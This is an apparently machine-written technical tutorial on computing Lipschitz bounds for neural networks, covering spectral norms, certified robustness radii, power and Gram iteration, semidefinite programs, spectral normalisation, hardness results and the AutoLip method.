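# Computing tight Lipschitz bounds on neural networks with spectral norms and semidefinite programming

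## What a Lipschitz bound says about a neural network

The Lipschitz constant of a function is the smallest number L such that the output never changes by more than L times the change in the input. If L is 2, an input change of 0.1 can change the output by at most 0.2. It is named after Rudolf Lipschitz, who wrote down an inequality of this kind in an 1864 study of Fourier series.

The Lipschitz constant has received new attention because tiny changes to a neural network's input can have large effects. An image classifier may recognise a photograph correctly but misclassify it after an attacker changes the pixels by amounts too small to see. Researchers call such altered inputs adversarial examples. A feed-forward network made of standard layers always has a finite Lipschitz constant (attention layers, the core of language models, are an exception), but its value is not known after training.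 The practical task is therefore to compute a Lipschitz bound, a number provably at least as large as the constant. A bound is tight when it is close to the constant.

The main use of such a bound is to show that a network resists attack, but it has others. A network that steers a machine can amplify disturbances, and *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks* (Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues, 2019) points out that a tight bound caps this amplification and so helps to prove a control loop stable. In learning theory, the constant appears in limits on how much worse a model does on new data than on its training data; *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) reviews these results. Wasserstein generative adversarial networks train an image generator against a scoring network, whose constant must be at most 1 because the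 distance the generator learns to minimise is a maximum over functions with that property.

### Slopes, Jacobians and spectral norms

For a function of one variable, the Lipschitz constant is the steepest slope, ignoring sign. A network with two neurons, the test network from here on, is enough to show this:

f(x) = ReLU(3x) - ReLU(x)

ReLU(z), the larger of z and 0, is a common activation function, the nonlinear step between two linear layers. The first layer multiplies x by the weights (3, 1) to give the inputs to the two neurons, and the last layer combines their outputs with the weights (1, -1), so f(x) = ReLU(3x) - ReLU(x). For negative x, both neurons output 0 and f(x) = 0. For positive x, they output 3x and x, so f(x) = 3x - x = 2x. The Lipschitz constant is the steepest slope, 2.

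Now suppose the second neuron has a bias (a constant added to its input) of -1, so that it computes ReLU(x - 1) and is active only when x exceeds 1. Between 0 and 1, only the first neuron is active and the slope is 3. The Lipschitz constant has risen to 3 even though the weights haven't changed.

For a network with many inputs and outputs, the Jacobian takes the place of the slope. It is the matrix of partial derivatives at a given input, with a row for each output and a column for each input. A small change in that input changes the output by approximately the Jacobian times the change. The spectral norm of a matrix, which equals its largest singular value, is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector's Euclidean length. The first weight matrix of the test network is the column (3, 1), which maps the number 1 to a vector of length √10 ≈ 3.16, and that length is its spectral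 norm. A linear layer has the same Jacobian everywhere, so its Lipschitz constant is the spectral norm of its weights. The bias has no effect because it cancels when one output is subtracted from another.

The Lipschitz constant of a whole network is the largest spectral norm that its Jacobian reaches over all inputs. Along a straight line from one input to another, each short step changes the output by at most the step's length times the local spectral norm, so the total change is at most the largest norm times the distance. No smaller constant works, because a short step in the direction that the Jacobian stretches most can come arbitrarily close to this bound. Scaman and Virmaux (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, base this formula on Rademacher's theorem that a Lipschitz function is differentiable almost everywhere. The formula therefore also holds for ReLU networks,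 despite their kinks.

The Jacobian of a ReLU network depends on the input only through the activation pattern, which lists the slope of each activation function at that input (1 if the neuron is on, 0 if it is off). The Jacobian of the test network is 3d₁ - d₂, where d₁ and d₂ are the slopes of its two ReLU neurons. There are four possible combinations of slopes, and the biases determine which of them occur.

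| Neurons that are on | Slope of the output | Test network | With the second bias at -1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 0 | x < 0 | x < 0 |
| both | 2 | x > 0 | x > 1 |
| first only | 3 | never | 0 < x < 1 |
| second only | -1 | never | never |

A network with n neurons has up to 2ⁿ activation patterns to check, and Scaman and Virmaux proved that computing the Lipschitz constant exactly is NP-hard even with a single hidden layer.

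### The certified radius

Suppose a classifier answers "yes" when the test network's output is positive and "no" otherwise. At x = 1 the output is 2, and the decision boundary, where the answer flips, is at x = 0, a distance of 1 away. The output and a Lipschitz bound L are enough to prove a lower bound on this distance. Moving the input by r changes the output by at most L times r, so the output stays positive while r is less than 2/L. The distance 2/L is called a certified radius because no smaller change to the input can change the classifier's answer.

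The exact bound, 2, certifies a radius of 1, which reaches the boundary. The bound 3 certifies 0.67, and the bound 4.47 certifies 0.45. At x = 0.2 the answer is still "yes", but only the exact bound proves it. The bound 4.47 is the product of the spectral norms of the two layers, √10 and √2. The bound 3 is the best that any method can obtain from the weights alone, because such a method must return the same bound for the test network and for its copy with the shifted bias, whose Lipschitz constant is 3.

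Most classifiers compute one score per class and answer with the class that scores highest. The margin M is the gap between the two top scores. Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, proved that no input change shorter than

M / (√2 · L)

can alter the answer, where L bounds the Lipschitz constant of the whole vector of scores. The square root of 2 comes from the worst case. An input change of length r moves the score vector by a length of at most L·r. The move that closes the gap fastest lowers the top score by L·r/√2 and raises a rival by the same amount, which narrows the margin by √2·L·r. Luo and colleagues give the general version for other ways of measuring length: when the size of a change is its largest single coordinate, for inputs and scores alike, the factor is 2 instead of √2.

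This worst case may be impossible in a given network, and then the formula certifies a smaller radius than it could. For example, the "yes or no" classifier can be written with two scores, f(x) for "yes" and a fixed 0 for "no". At x = 1 the margin is 2 and the constant of the score vector is 2, so the formula certifies 0.71, although the boundary is at distance 1. The formula allows for the "no" score rising as the "yes" score falls, but here the "no" score is fixed. Bounding the difference between the two scores directly gives the full distance, since f(x) - 0 has constant 2 and 2/2 is 1. Tsuzuku and colleagues offer such a variant for networks that end in a linear layer, with a separate factor for each pair of classes. *Certified Robustness via Dynamic Margin Maximization and Improved Lipschitz Regularization* (2023) uses the same idea in its training objective, which divides each score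 difference by its own Lipschitz constant and takes the smallest result.

A large margin does not guarantee robustness without a value for L, because multiplying all scores by ten multiplies both the margin and the Lipschitz constant by ten and leaves the decision boundary where it was. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras et al., 2026) plots the margin of a ResNet-56, an ordinary image classifier, around one CIFAR-10 image. The margin is 10.2 at the image and falls to zero within a distance of about 0.07, so by the formula above, the network's Lipschitz constant must be at least about 100. For comparison, the paper also plots a 1-Lipschitz network, built so that its constant cannot exceed 1. Its certified radius at the same image is about 0.24.

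A certified radius guarantees that the classifier gives the same answer everywhere within that radius, even if that answer is wrong. Researchers therefore usually report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs on which the classifier is right and the certified radius reaches a chosen size.

### Global and local constants

A global constant holds for all inputs. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (Xu and Sivaranjani, 2025) defines a local constant as the smallest L that works for every pair of inputs in a stated region, typically a ball around one data point. The local constant never exceeds the global one and may be much smaller. In the network with the shifted bias, the global constant is 3, but the slope is 2 everywhere between 1 and 5, so the local constant there is 2. The rule about the largest spectral norm of the Jacobian also holds on any convex region, such as a ball, because the straight line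 between any two points in the region stays inside it.

A certificate from a local constant must stop at the edge of its region. Take x = 3 in the shifted network, where the output is 7. Dividing by the local constant 2 gives 3.5, yet the boundary lies only 3 away, at x = 0. The division went wrong because the constant 2 covers inputs within distance 2 of x = 3, and the steeper stretch begins just beyond. The correct certified radius is the smaller of 3.5 and 2, which is 2. (The global constant does better here: 7/3 is 2.33.)

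How much a user loses by using a global bound depends on the network. In 2018, Tsuzuku and colleagues compared four distances: the radius from their computed bound, the radius that the true global constant would give, the radius that the local constant would give, and the length of the smallest successful attack. Each is at most as large as the next. On a small network trained in the ordinary way, the estimated ratios of each distance to the one before it were 39.9, 1.13 and 1.82. Nearly all the loss therefore came from the looseness of the computed bound, and very little from using a global constant instead of a local one. Because they could estimate the true constants only from the largest gradients they found, 39.9 may overstate that looseness. After training that kept the bound small, the ratios dropped to 1.42, 1.02 and 1.15.

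### Why sampling cannot certify

The largest spectral norm of the Jacobian over a sample of inputs is easy to compute with automatic differentiation, but it is only a lower bound on L, since the steepest place may lie between the samples. Suppose we draw 100 inputs at random between -100 and 100 for the network with the shifted bias. The stretch with slope 3 fills one part in 200 of that range, so about six times in ten all 100 samples miss it and the estimate is 2. At x = 1 this network outputs 3, so the estimate gives a radius of 1.5, although the boundary is at distance 1. An underestimate of L always makes the radius too large, so a certificate needs an upper bound.

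The best-known attempt to improve on plain sampling is CLEVER, a robustness score from *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2018), by Tsui-Wei Weng and colleagues. They sample gradient norms in a ball around an input, fit an extreme-value distribution, and take its upper end as the local Lipschitz constant. The result is often informative, but it is an estimate rather than a bound. *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (Goodfellow, 2018) gives a counterexample that works for any network, in which a staircase function first rounds each input to one of 255 levels per unit. The composed network behaves almost as before, including under attack, but its gradient is zero nearly everywhere, so CLEVER rates it as highly robust. Replacing each jump with a steep, narrow ramp makes the function Lipschitz, but the samples still miss the ramps.

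The same error can occur in methods that aim at an upper bound. Brau and colleagues warn that power iteration, the usual way to compute a spectral norm, approaches the true value from below, so stopping it early gives an L that is too small.

Sampling is still useful as a check. The largest sampled value is a lower limit on the Lipschitz constant and a proved bound is an upper limit, so the gap between them is the most by which the proved bound can exceed the constant. Xu and Sivaranjani make this comparison for local bounds. As they shrink the ball around an input, their certified bounds fall nearly to the spectral norm of the Jacobian at its centre.

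### Slope restriction and semidefinite programs

Several methods prove a bound without checking each activation pattern. The only fact they use about each activation function is that it is slope-restricted on some interval, meaning that the line through any two points of its graph has a slope in that interval. For ReLU, the interval is [0, 1]. For example, between the inputs -1 and 2, ReLU rises from 0 to 2, a slope of 2/3.

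The slope interval assumed for an activation function affects how tight the bound is. Scaman and Virmaux listed the sigmoid function with a Lipschitz constant of 1, but Luo and colleagues show that the exact value is 1/4. The older figure is still valid, but it loosens the bound by a factor of four at each sigmoid layer. For GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, Luo and colleagues find a constant of about 1.13, so the interval from 0 to 1 would be too narrow. Local methods get tighter bounds by narrowing the interval. If a ReLU neuron stays on throughout a region, all its chords there have slope exactly 1. Near x = 1, both neurons of the test network stay on, so the slope of the output is 3 - 1 = 2.

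Let Δv be the change in a neuron's input between two points, and Δy the change in its output. For ReLU, Δy always lies between 0 and Δv, which is the same as saying

Δy · (Δv - Δy) ≥ 0.

This inequality is quadratic, and semidefinite programs (SDPs) are suited to combining quadratic inequalities. An SDP minimises a linear function of some unknowns while requiring that a matrix whose entries are linear in those unknowns has no negative eigenvalues. For a symmetric 2-by-2 matrix with a and c on the diagonal and b in the other two places, this means that a ≥ 0, c ≥ 0 and ac ≥ b², or equivalently that ap² + 2bpq + cq² ≥ 0 for all real p and q.

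A single neuron, y = ReLU(3x), gives the smallest useful example. Its Lipschitz constant is 3. Fazlyab and colleagues' method, cut down to this case, has two unknowns, ρ and t ≥ 0, and minimises ρ subject to this matrix having no negative eigenvalue:

```
[   ρ      -3t   ]
[  -3t    2t - 1 ]
```

Put p = Δx and q = Δy. The matrix condition then gives, after rearranging,

ρ·Δx² - Δy² ≥ 2t · Δy · (3Δx - Δy).

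The right-hand side is 2t times the slope restriction, with Δv = 3Δx, so it is never negative. Hence Δy² ≤ ρ·Δx², and √ρ is a Lipschitz bound.

The last step is to make ρ as small as possible. The condition ac ≥ b² becomes ρ(2t - 1) ≥ 9t². At t = 2 the smallest possible ρ is 12, which gives a bound of √12 ≈ 3.46. At t = 1 it is 9, which gives 3, the exact Lipschitz constant. Any t above 1/2 gives a valid bound, and the solver finds the best one. The number t is called a multiplier, a non-negative weight on the constraint that describes one neuron. A larger network has one multiplier per neuron, collected in a diagonal matrix T, and the matrix in the program also gains a row and a column for each neuron.

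## Multiplying the spectral norms of the layers, from 2013

Work on Lipschitz bounds for neural networks began with *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), the paper that named adversarial examples. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues found that they could make every network they studied misclassify images with changes people could hardly see. To find out how such small changes could grow so large, they bounded how far each layer can stretch a change in its input.

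"Intriguing properties of neural networks" gives Lipschitz bounds for the layers of AlexNet, an image classifier with five convolutional layers (which slide small filters over the image) and three fully connected ones. In order, the bounds are 2.75, 10, 7, 7.5, 11, 3.12, 4 and 4. Their product is about 790,000, not counting AlexNet's contrast-normalisation layers, which add factors of their own. With a Lipschitz bound that large, a margin of 10 gives a certified radius of about 0.000009.

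Szegedy and colleagues concluded that a small bound proves that no adversarial examples exist within a certain distance, though a large one does not prove that they exist. They suggested penalising the bound of each layer during training, but did not try it.

### The product bound

The proof follows two inputs through the network. Suppose that they lie a distance r apart. The first linear layer multiplies their difference by the weight matrix W₁ (the bias cancels), so the distance afterwards is at most ‖W₁‖·r, where ‖W₁‖ is the spectral norm. ReLU never moves two numbers further apart, so the distance does not grow there. The same two steps apply at every later layer, and after K layers

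‖f(x) - f(x′)‖ ≤ ‖W_K‖ · … · ‖W₂‖ · ‖W₁‖ · ‖x - x′‖.

The product of the spectral norms is therefore a Lipschitz bound, called the product bound. Max-pooling, which keeps the largest value in each patch, also does not increase distances, so it adds no factor.

For the test network, the product bound is 4.47, more than twice the Lipschitz constant. The product would be exact only if the first layer's output changed in the direction that the last layer stretches most. But the first layer turns any change in x into a change along (3, 1), so both neurons' inputs rise or fall together, while the last layer stretches a change by √2 only along (1, -1), where one neuron rises as the other falls.

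The product also depends on how one measures length between the layers. *Regularisation of Neural Networks by Enforcing Lipschitz Continuity* (Gouk, Frank and colleagues, 2018) uses two alternatives to Euclidean length. If the length of a vector is its largest absolute coordinate, the norm of a matrix is its largest row sum of absolute values. If the length is the sum of the absolute coordinates, the norm is the largest column sum. Both norms can be computed exactly in one pass over the weights. The test network has a single input and a single output, for which all three measures agree, so each product bounds the same constant. The row sums give 3 · 2 = 6, and the column sums give 4 · 1 = 4, which is a tighter bound here than the spectral norms give.

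Each extra layer adds another chance of a mismatch. Scaman and Virmaux trained ReLU networks with only two inputs, so that a grid search could find the Lipschitz constant almost exactly. With 4 layers the product bound was 33 and the grid search found 6.6. With 10 layers the figures were 19,248 and 17.1.

Such a search is infeasible on large image classifiers, but sampling gives a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant. *On Lipschitz Bounds of General Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) reports layer-wise bounds of 2,510 for an AlexNet and 9.67 × 10¹² for the deeper GoogleNet. The largest ratios of output change to input change among the sampled images were 0.0073 and 0.048. The true constants lie between these ratios and the layer-wise bounds, a range of fourteen orders of magnitude for GoogleNet. The bound also varies between trained copies of the same network. Scaman and Virmaux obtained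 3.62 × 10⁷ for AlexNet and attributed the difference from the 2013 figures to different weights.

Residual networks add the input of each block of layers to its output. The Lipschitz constant of a sum is at most the sum of the constants, and the constant of the unchanged input is 1, so Gouk and colleagues bound a residual block's constant by 1 plus the product of its layers' constants. Even if that product is only 1 in every block, each block contributes a factor of 2, and ten blocks give a bound of 1,024.

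### Power iteration

The bound needs the spectral norm of every layer. A singular value decomposition, which computes all the singular values, is affordable once for a fully connected layer of moderate size, but too slow to repeat at every training step. The usual method is power iteration, which finds only the largest singular value:

1. Start with a random vector v.
2. Compute u = Wv.
3. Compute Wᵀu, where Wᵀ is W with rows and columns exchanged, and rescale the result to length 1. This is the new v.
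4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for as many rounds as needed, and return the length of Wv.

Each round multiplies the component of v along each singular direction by the square of that direction's singular value, so the component with the largest singular value grows relative to the others. For a matrix with singular values 2 and 1, the ratio of the first component to the second quadruples each round. If the values are 2 and 1.99, the ratio grows by only 1% per round, and convergence is slow.

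Power iteration approaches the spectral norm of W from below because it computes the length of Wv for one unit vector v, while the spectral norm is the maximum of that length over all unit vectors. The result is too low unless v attains that maximum.

### Convolutional layers

A convolution is also a linear map, but its matrix W is huge. A layer with 64 input and 64 output channels and 3×3 filters has 36,864 weights, but on a 32×32 image W has 65,536 rows and as many columns, or 4.3 billion entries. Gouk and colleagues avoid building W by running the convolution to multiply by W and the transposed convolution, which deep learning libraries provide for backpropagation, to multiply by Wᵀ. Each step of power iteration then takes one forward and one backward pass on a single vector, and automatically accounts for the layer's padding and stride. *Generalizable Adversarial Training via Spectral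 Normalization* (2018) describes the same procedure for adversarial training.

Scaman and Virmaux found a version that does not even need the transposed operation. For a layer f(x) = Mx + b, they define

g(x) = ½ ‖f(x) - f(0)‖².

Subtracting f(0) removes the bias, so g(x) = ½‖Mx‖². Its gradient is MᵀMx, which is one round of power iteration before rescaling. Automatic differentiation can compute the gradient for any layer of this form. For example, the first layer of the test network has g(x) = ½(9x² + x²) = 5x². The gradient is 10x, so MᵀM = 10 and the spectral norm is √10.

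Szegedy and colleagues had used Fourier analysis instead. When the stride is 1, a wave that passes through a convolution keeps its frequency and changes only in height and phase, although channels can mix. The huge matrix therefore splits into one small matrix per frequency, with a row for each output channel and a column for each input channel. The layer's norm is the largest spectral norm among these small matrices. In the example above, 1,024 matrices of size 64×64 replace the single large one. This split is exact if the image wraps round at its edges. If the layer pads the edges with zeros, the result is still an upper bound, provided that the search covers all frequencies and not only those that fit the image.

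Several early methods computed a convolutional layer's spectral norm with a shortcut that takes less computation but gives the wrong value. They flattened the filters into a matrix with one row per output channel and took the spectral norm of that matrix. For example, the one-dimensional filter (1, 1, 1) adds up three neighbouring values. It multiplies a long constant signal by 3, and its spectral norm is 3, but the flattened filter is a single row with norm √3 ≈ 1.73. Gouk and colleagues compared the two calculations on randomly chosen filters and found very different results each time.

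Cisse, Bojanowski and colleagues (2017) derived a correction factor for the shortcut in *Parseval Networks*. A filter of width 2k + 1 uses each input value at most 2k + 1 times, so the layer's norm is at most √(2k + 1) times the flattened norm. This bound is exact for the filter (1, 1, 1), where it gives √3 · √3 = 3, but loose for (0, 1, 0), which copies its input and has norm 1, where it gives 1.73.

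### Bounds that err upward

A strict certificate needs a method that never underestimates the spectral norm. Gram iteration, from *Efficient Bound of Lipschitz Constant for Convolutional Layers by Gram Iteration* (Delattre and colleagues, 2023), is one such method. It replaces W by WᵀW and repeats this on the result, squaring all the singular values at each step. After some number of steps, it computes the Frobenius norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared singular values and so is at least as large as the largest one. Taking the matching root (the square root after one step, the fourth root after two) undoes the squaring and gives an upper bound on the spectral norm of W.

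For a matrix with singular values 2 and 1, the two methods converge to the norm of 2, one from below and the other from above. Power iteration starts from a vector with equal components along both singular directions.

| Steps | Power iteration | Gram iteration |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.581 | 2.236 |
| 1 | 1.955 | 2.031 |
| 2 | 1.997 | 2.001 |

Delattre and colleagues proved that convergence is almost quadratic, so the number of correct digits roughly doubles at each step. If the two largest singular values are equal, the error only halves at each step. Each step takes more computation than a step of power iteration because it multiplies whole matrices rather than a matrix by a vector.

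The repeated squaring soon produces numbers too large for a computer to store, so the algorithm rescales the matrix at each step. *Spectral Norm of Convolutional Layers with Circular and Zero Paddings* (2024) stresses that the algorithm must undo the accumulated scaling at the end, or the result may no longer be an upper bound. The same paper shows that the Frobenius norm can be replaced by any matrix norm for which the norm of a product never exceeds the product of the norms. The theorem also covers complex matrices, so the iteration can run on the small Fourier matrices of a convolution.

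### Keeping the norms small during training

Once the spectral norms of layers could be computed quickly, researchers began to control them during training. Four methods appeared within about a year. Each changes the singular values differently, as a layer with singular values 2 and 1 illustrates.

*Parseval networks* pull every singular value towards 1. After each ordinary training step, Cisse and colleagues apply the update

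W ← (1 + β)W - βWWᵀW,

which changes each singular value s to s + β(s - s³). Values above 1 fall, values below 1 rise, and 1 stays where it is, so the example layer drifts towards 1 and 1. With β = 0.0003, their setting for the CIFAR image datasets, a singular value of 2 falls by only 0.0018 per step. The constraint therefore holds approximately, but the measured singular values clustered tightly around 1. For convolutions they divide the output by √(2k + 1), and in residual networks they replace each sum with a weighted average whose weights add up to 1, which stops the doubling from block to block. The last layer has only ordinary weight decay (a penalty on the squares of all weights), so the constant of the whole network can exceed 1.

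They tested the networks with a one-step attack that moves each pixel up or down by the same amount, in whichever direction raises the error. For attacks with about one hundredth the norm of the image, accuracy on CIFAR-100 rose from 44.6% to 55.4%, and accuracy on clean images rose from 79.7% to 80.7%. Ordinary networks trained on adversarial examples did slightly better under attack, at 56.7%, and combining the two methods reached 58.9%. These 2017 figures are not certificates, since a stronger attack could have lowered accuracy further.

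Yoshida and Miyato (2017), in *Spectral Norm Regularization for Improving the Generalizability of Deep Learning*, instead add a penalty to the training objective, proportional to the sum of the squared spectral norms. Its gradient changes only the largest singular value of each layer. In the example layer, it lowers the singular value of 2 and leaves the 1 unchanged, whereas weight decay shrinks both in proportion. They aimed to improve accuracy on new data, not resistance to attack. A DenseNet, a convolutional image classifier, trained on CIFAR-100 in batches of 4,096 images reached a test accuracy of 69.7% with the spectral penalty, 67.1% with weight decay and 63.9% with neither. In batches of 64, weight decay did better, at 71.8% against 70.9%.

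The penalised layers had much more even singular values than ordinary ones. But a layer can still keep a large norm if that reduces the training error enough, so the penalty does not guarantee any limit on the product bound. Gouk and colleagues also object that the penalty adds the squared norms, while the Lipschitz bound multiplies the norms. Norms of 4 and 1 have the same product as norms of 2 and 2, but incur about twice the penalty (17 against 8).

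*Spectral Normalization for Generative Adversarial Networks* (Miyato, Kataoka and colleagues, 2018) introduced spectral normalisation, which divides each weight matrix by its spectral norm before using it. The example layer's singular values become 1 and 0.5. The ratios between singular values don't change, and training gains nothing by scaling up the weights because the division cancels the increase.

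They apply it to the discriminator, the network that learns to tell generated images from real ones. The weights change only a little between training steps, so the vector from the last power iteration is still nearly right. They reuse it and run one round per step, since computing the norm from scratch each time would be slow. The resulting norms mostly stayed between 1 and 1.05, although two of the seven convolutional layers were off by more than 0.1 early in training.

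But those are the norms of flattened filters. By the argument of Cisse and colleagues, extended to two dimensions, the true norm of the convolution can be up to 3 times larger for a 3×3 layer with stride 1, and up to 2 times larger for a 4×4 layer with stride 2. The discriminator has four 3×3 layers and three 4×4 layers, so even with perfectly normalised filters the proven bound is 3⁴ · 2³ = 648, not 1. Miyato and colleagues note that the true norm differs by a fixed factor. This matters little for training an image generator, but it would matter for a certificate.

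Spectral normalisation became popular because it improved image quality. On CIFAR-10 it achieved a Fréchet inception distance, which measures how far generated images are from real ones, of 29.3, compared with 40.2 for the gradient penalty, then a leading alternative. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, GANs whose discriminators had no normalisation failed early in training, while those with spectral normalisation produced recognisable images.

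The same paper compares spectral normalisation with orthonormal regularisation, which, like the Parseval update, aims to make all singular values equal 1. Orthonormal regularisation matched spectral normalisation on CIFAR-10 and initially beat it on STL-10, but its results got worse as the experimenters widened the last convolutional layer, while those of spectral normalisation held up. The paper's explanation is that equal singular values force the network to use every feature, including those it should discard.

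Gouk and colleagues use projection, which lets an ordinary training step change the weights freely and then scales down any layer whose norm exceeds a chosen cap. With a cap of 1, the example layer again ends up with singular values 1 and 0.5, but a cap of 3 leaves it unchanged. Spectral normalisation, by contrast, also scales up layers whose norm is below 1. *MaxGain* (2018), a follow-up on regularisation, lets the user set the cap for each layer. The gap between training and test accuracy was small with a small cap and grew with a larger one. Projection alone did about as well as the best regularisers of the time, and combining it with them improved results further. Researchers have since paired such caps with Muon, an optimiser that evens out the singular values of each weight update, to train transformers.

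One-step power iteration is still used. *Transformed Latent Variable Multi-Output Gaussian Processes* (2026) gives the algorithm with a chosen cap on the spectral norm in place of 1, and describes its output as "(approximately)" normalised. The approximation error matters more in deeper networks because the bound multiplies the layers' norms. If each of 50 layers has a norm of 1.05 instead of 1, the product bound is 11.5.

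### What a cap on the product rules out

Capping every layer's spectral norm limits the product bound, but the network's actual Lipschitz constant may be far below that bound. Dividing the test network's layers by √10 and √2 brings the product bound to 1 but leaves a steepest slope of 2/4.47 ≈ 0.45, less than half the slope the cap allows.

Rearranging the weights does not always make the product bound tight. The absolute value |x| has Lipschitz constant 1, and a ReLU network can compute it as ReLU(x) + ReLU(-x). *Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples* (2018) points out that this network has a product bound of 2 when the length of a vector is its largest coordinate in absolute value. No ReLU network with one hidden layer and a product bound of 1 in that norm can compute |x|, because the slope of |x| jumps by 2 at zero. Each ReLU neuron can change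 the slope of the output only once, by at most the size of its input weight times its output weight. If the largest input weight times the sum of the output weights (all in absolute value) is at most 1, these changes add up to at most 1.

The paper extends the argument to deeper networks by adding up all the changes in a function's slope. The function sin(x) never gets steeper than 1, but its slope keeps swinging between 1 and -1, so no finite cap is enough to approximate it arbitrarily well along the whole line.

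Researchers now rarely use the product bound to certify networks after ordinary training. Brau and colleagues call the bound overly pessimistic and add that a tighter estimate alone would not be enough, because ordinary training does not push the decision boundary away from the data. Most current work on certified networks therefore uses layers that are 1-Lipschitz by construction, so the constants to be multiplied are known in advance.

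## Virmaux and Scaman's hardness proof, AutoLip and SeqLip, 2018

On the ten-layer network with two inputs, the product bound was more than a thousand times the Lipschitz constant. Scaman and Virmaux proved that no fast algorithm can compute the constant itself, under an assumption that nearly all computer scientists share. They then developed two methods that compute a bound instead. AutoLip extends the product bound to networks whose layers branch and merge. SeqLip tightens it for networks whose layers form a chain.

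### Why the exact constant is hard to compute

Here, an algorithm is fast if its running time grows no quicker than some fixed power of its input size. Nobody knows a fast algorithm for any NP-hard problem, and finding one would give fast algorithms for thousands of other problems for which nobody has found one. To prove that a problem is NP-hard, one shows that a fast algorithm for it would give a fast algorithm for a problem already known to be NP-hard.

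Scaman and Virmaux do this with a network that has one hidden layer and output weights all equal to 1:

f(x) = ReLU(w₁·x) + … + ReLU(wₙ·x)

The input x and the weight vectors w₁, …, wₙ all have n coordinates. The gradient at x is the sum of the weight vectors of the neurons that are on at x. If the weight vectors are linearly independent, we can produce any activation pattern by choosing a positive value of wₖ·x for each neuron that should be on and a negative value for each that should be off, then solving the n linear equations for x. The Lipschitz constant is therefore the length of the longest vector that is a sum of some subset of the weight vectors.

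Let σₖ be 1 if the sum includes wₖ and 0 if it does not. The squared length of the sum is

σᵀHσ = Σᵢ Σⱼ σᵢ σⱼ (wᵢ·wⱼ),

where the matrix H holds the inner products of the weight vectors. This is a convex quadratic function of σ, and any symmetric matrix H with positive eigenvalues can arise in this way from a suitable choice of weights. A convex function on a cube is always largest at a corner, so it makes no difference whether the σₖ may take only the values 0 and 1 or anything in between. An algorithm for Lipschitz constants would thus maximise any convex quadratic of this kind over a cube, which is a known NP-hard problem.

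Splitting a graph shows where the difficulty comes from. Give each node the number 0 or 1, and add up (σᵢ - σⱼ)² over all the edges. This sum is a convex quadratic, and it counts the edges whose two ends received different numbers. Maximising it is the max-cut problem, a classic NP-hard problem. (Adding a tiny multiple of the sum of the σᵢ² makes the eigenvalues positive and still leaves a largest cut as the winner.)

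The proof depends on every activation pattern being possible, unlike in the test network, whose weights 3 and 1 are multiples of each other.

The theorem shows only that the problem is hard in the worst case, and one reviewer for NIPS 2018, which accepted the paper, ranked it among the less interesting contributions for that reason. It also covers only exact computation, leaving open whether a good approximation might be easy. *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks* (2020) later ruled that out for two other norms.

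The exact Lipschitz constant of a one-hidden-layer network is easier to compute when the network has very few inputs. With two inputs, each hidden neuron switches on or off along a line in the plane, and 100 lines cut the plane into at most 5,051 regions. Checking the gradient in each region gives the exact constant. But with ten inputs, 100 neurons can produce about 19 trillion regions. In *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025) proved that if the satisfiability problem for logical formulas takes exponential time, as is commonly assumed, no algorithm does essentially better than listing the regions. They also extended the NP-hardness theorem from Euclidean length to the other p-norms.

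Their proof about few inputs needs output weights of both signs, while the network in Scaman and Virmaux's proof has only positive ones. Such a network is convex, which makes some tasks easy, such as finding the input with the lowest output. It was unknown whether convexity also makes the Lipschitz constant easier to compute when there are few inputs until 2026, when several groups showed that it does not. Dewasurendra and Jayawardhana (2026), in *Convex Networks Remain Hard to Certify*, proved this even for networks in which each hidden neuron has at most nine nonzero weights. Das, Froese and colleagues (2026), in *Parameterized Complexity of $L_p$-Lipschitz Constants for Input Convex Neural Networks*, prove a lower bound on running time that is closer to the time needed to list the regions. They mention three other proofs that appeared independently, one of them produced by an AI pipeline.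 They also trace the longest-sum problem to 1990, when Bodlaender and colleagues proved it NP-hard in work that did not involve neural networks.

The Euclidean norm makes this network's Lipschitz constant hard to compute. If one instead measures an input change by the sum of its absolute coordinates, the Lipschitz constant becomes the largest coordinate, in absolute value, that any sum of weight vectors can have. One can find it by totaling the positive entries and the negative entries in each coordinate separately, which takes one pass over the weights.

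### AutoLip

AutoLip applies to any function that a program computes in a series of simple steps. It moves forward through the steps and gives each intermediate result a Lipschitz bound with respect to the input:

1. Give the input x the bound 1.
2. At each step, look at every earlier result that the step uses. Take the largest size that the step's derivative with respect to that result can have, and multiply it by that result's bound. Add up these products to get the bound for the new result.
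3. Return the bound of the last result.

This is the chain rule with every derivative replaced by its largest possible size. Scaman and Virmaux illustrate it on a function with an adjustable weight. With that weight set to 2, the function is

f(x) = ln(1 + e^(x/2)) + |x/2 - 2 sin(x)|.

| Step | Result | Calculation | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | x | | 1 |
| 1 | a = x/2 | ½ · 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | c = 2 | does not depend on x | 0 |
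| 3 | s = sin(x) | 1 · 1 | 1 |
| 4 | d = a - c·s | 1 · 0.5 + 2 · 1 | 2.5 |
| 5 | \|d\| | 1 · 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 6 | ln(1 + eᵃ) | 1 · 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 7 | sum of steps 5 and 6 | 1 · 2.5 + 1 · 0.5 | 3 |

The bound is exact here. For large x the slope of the logarithm approaches ½, and wherever cos x = -1 the other term has slope ½ + 2, so the total slope comes arbitrarily close to 3.

Step 4 multiplies s by c, so its derivative with respect to s is c. If c could be any number, this derivative would be unbounded. AutoLip avoids this by fixing every result that does not depend on x at its actual value, so here c is 2. When both factors depend on the input, as in an attention layer, neither can be fixed and AutoLip gives no finite bound.

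In a plain feed-forward network, each layer uses only the previous layer's output, so the sum in each step has a single term. This gives the product bound, since each linear layer multiplies the bound by the spectral norm of its weights and each ReLU layer multiplies it by 1. Scaman and Virmaux use power iteration to compute the spectral norms.

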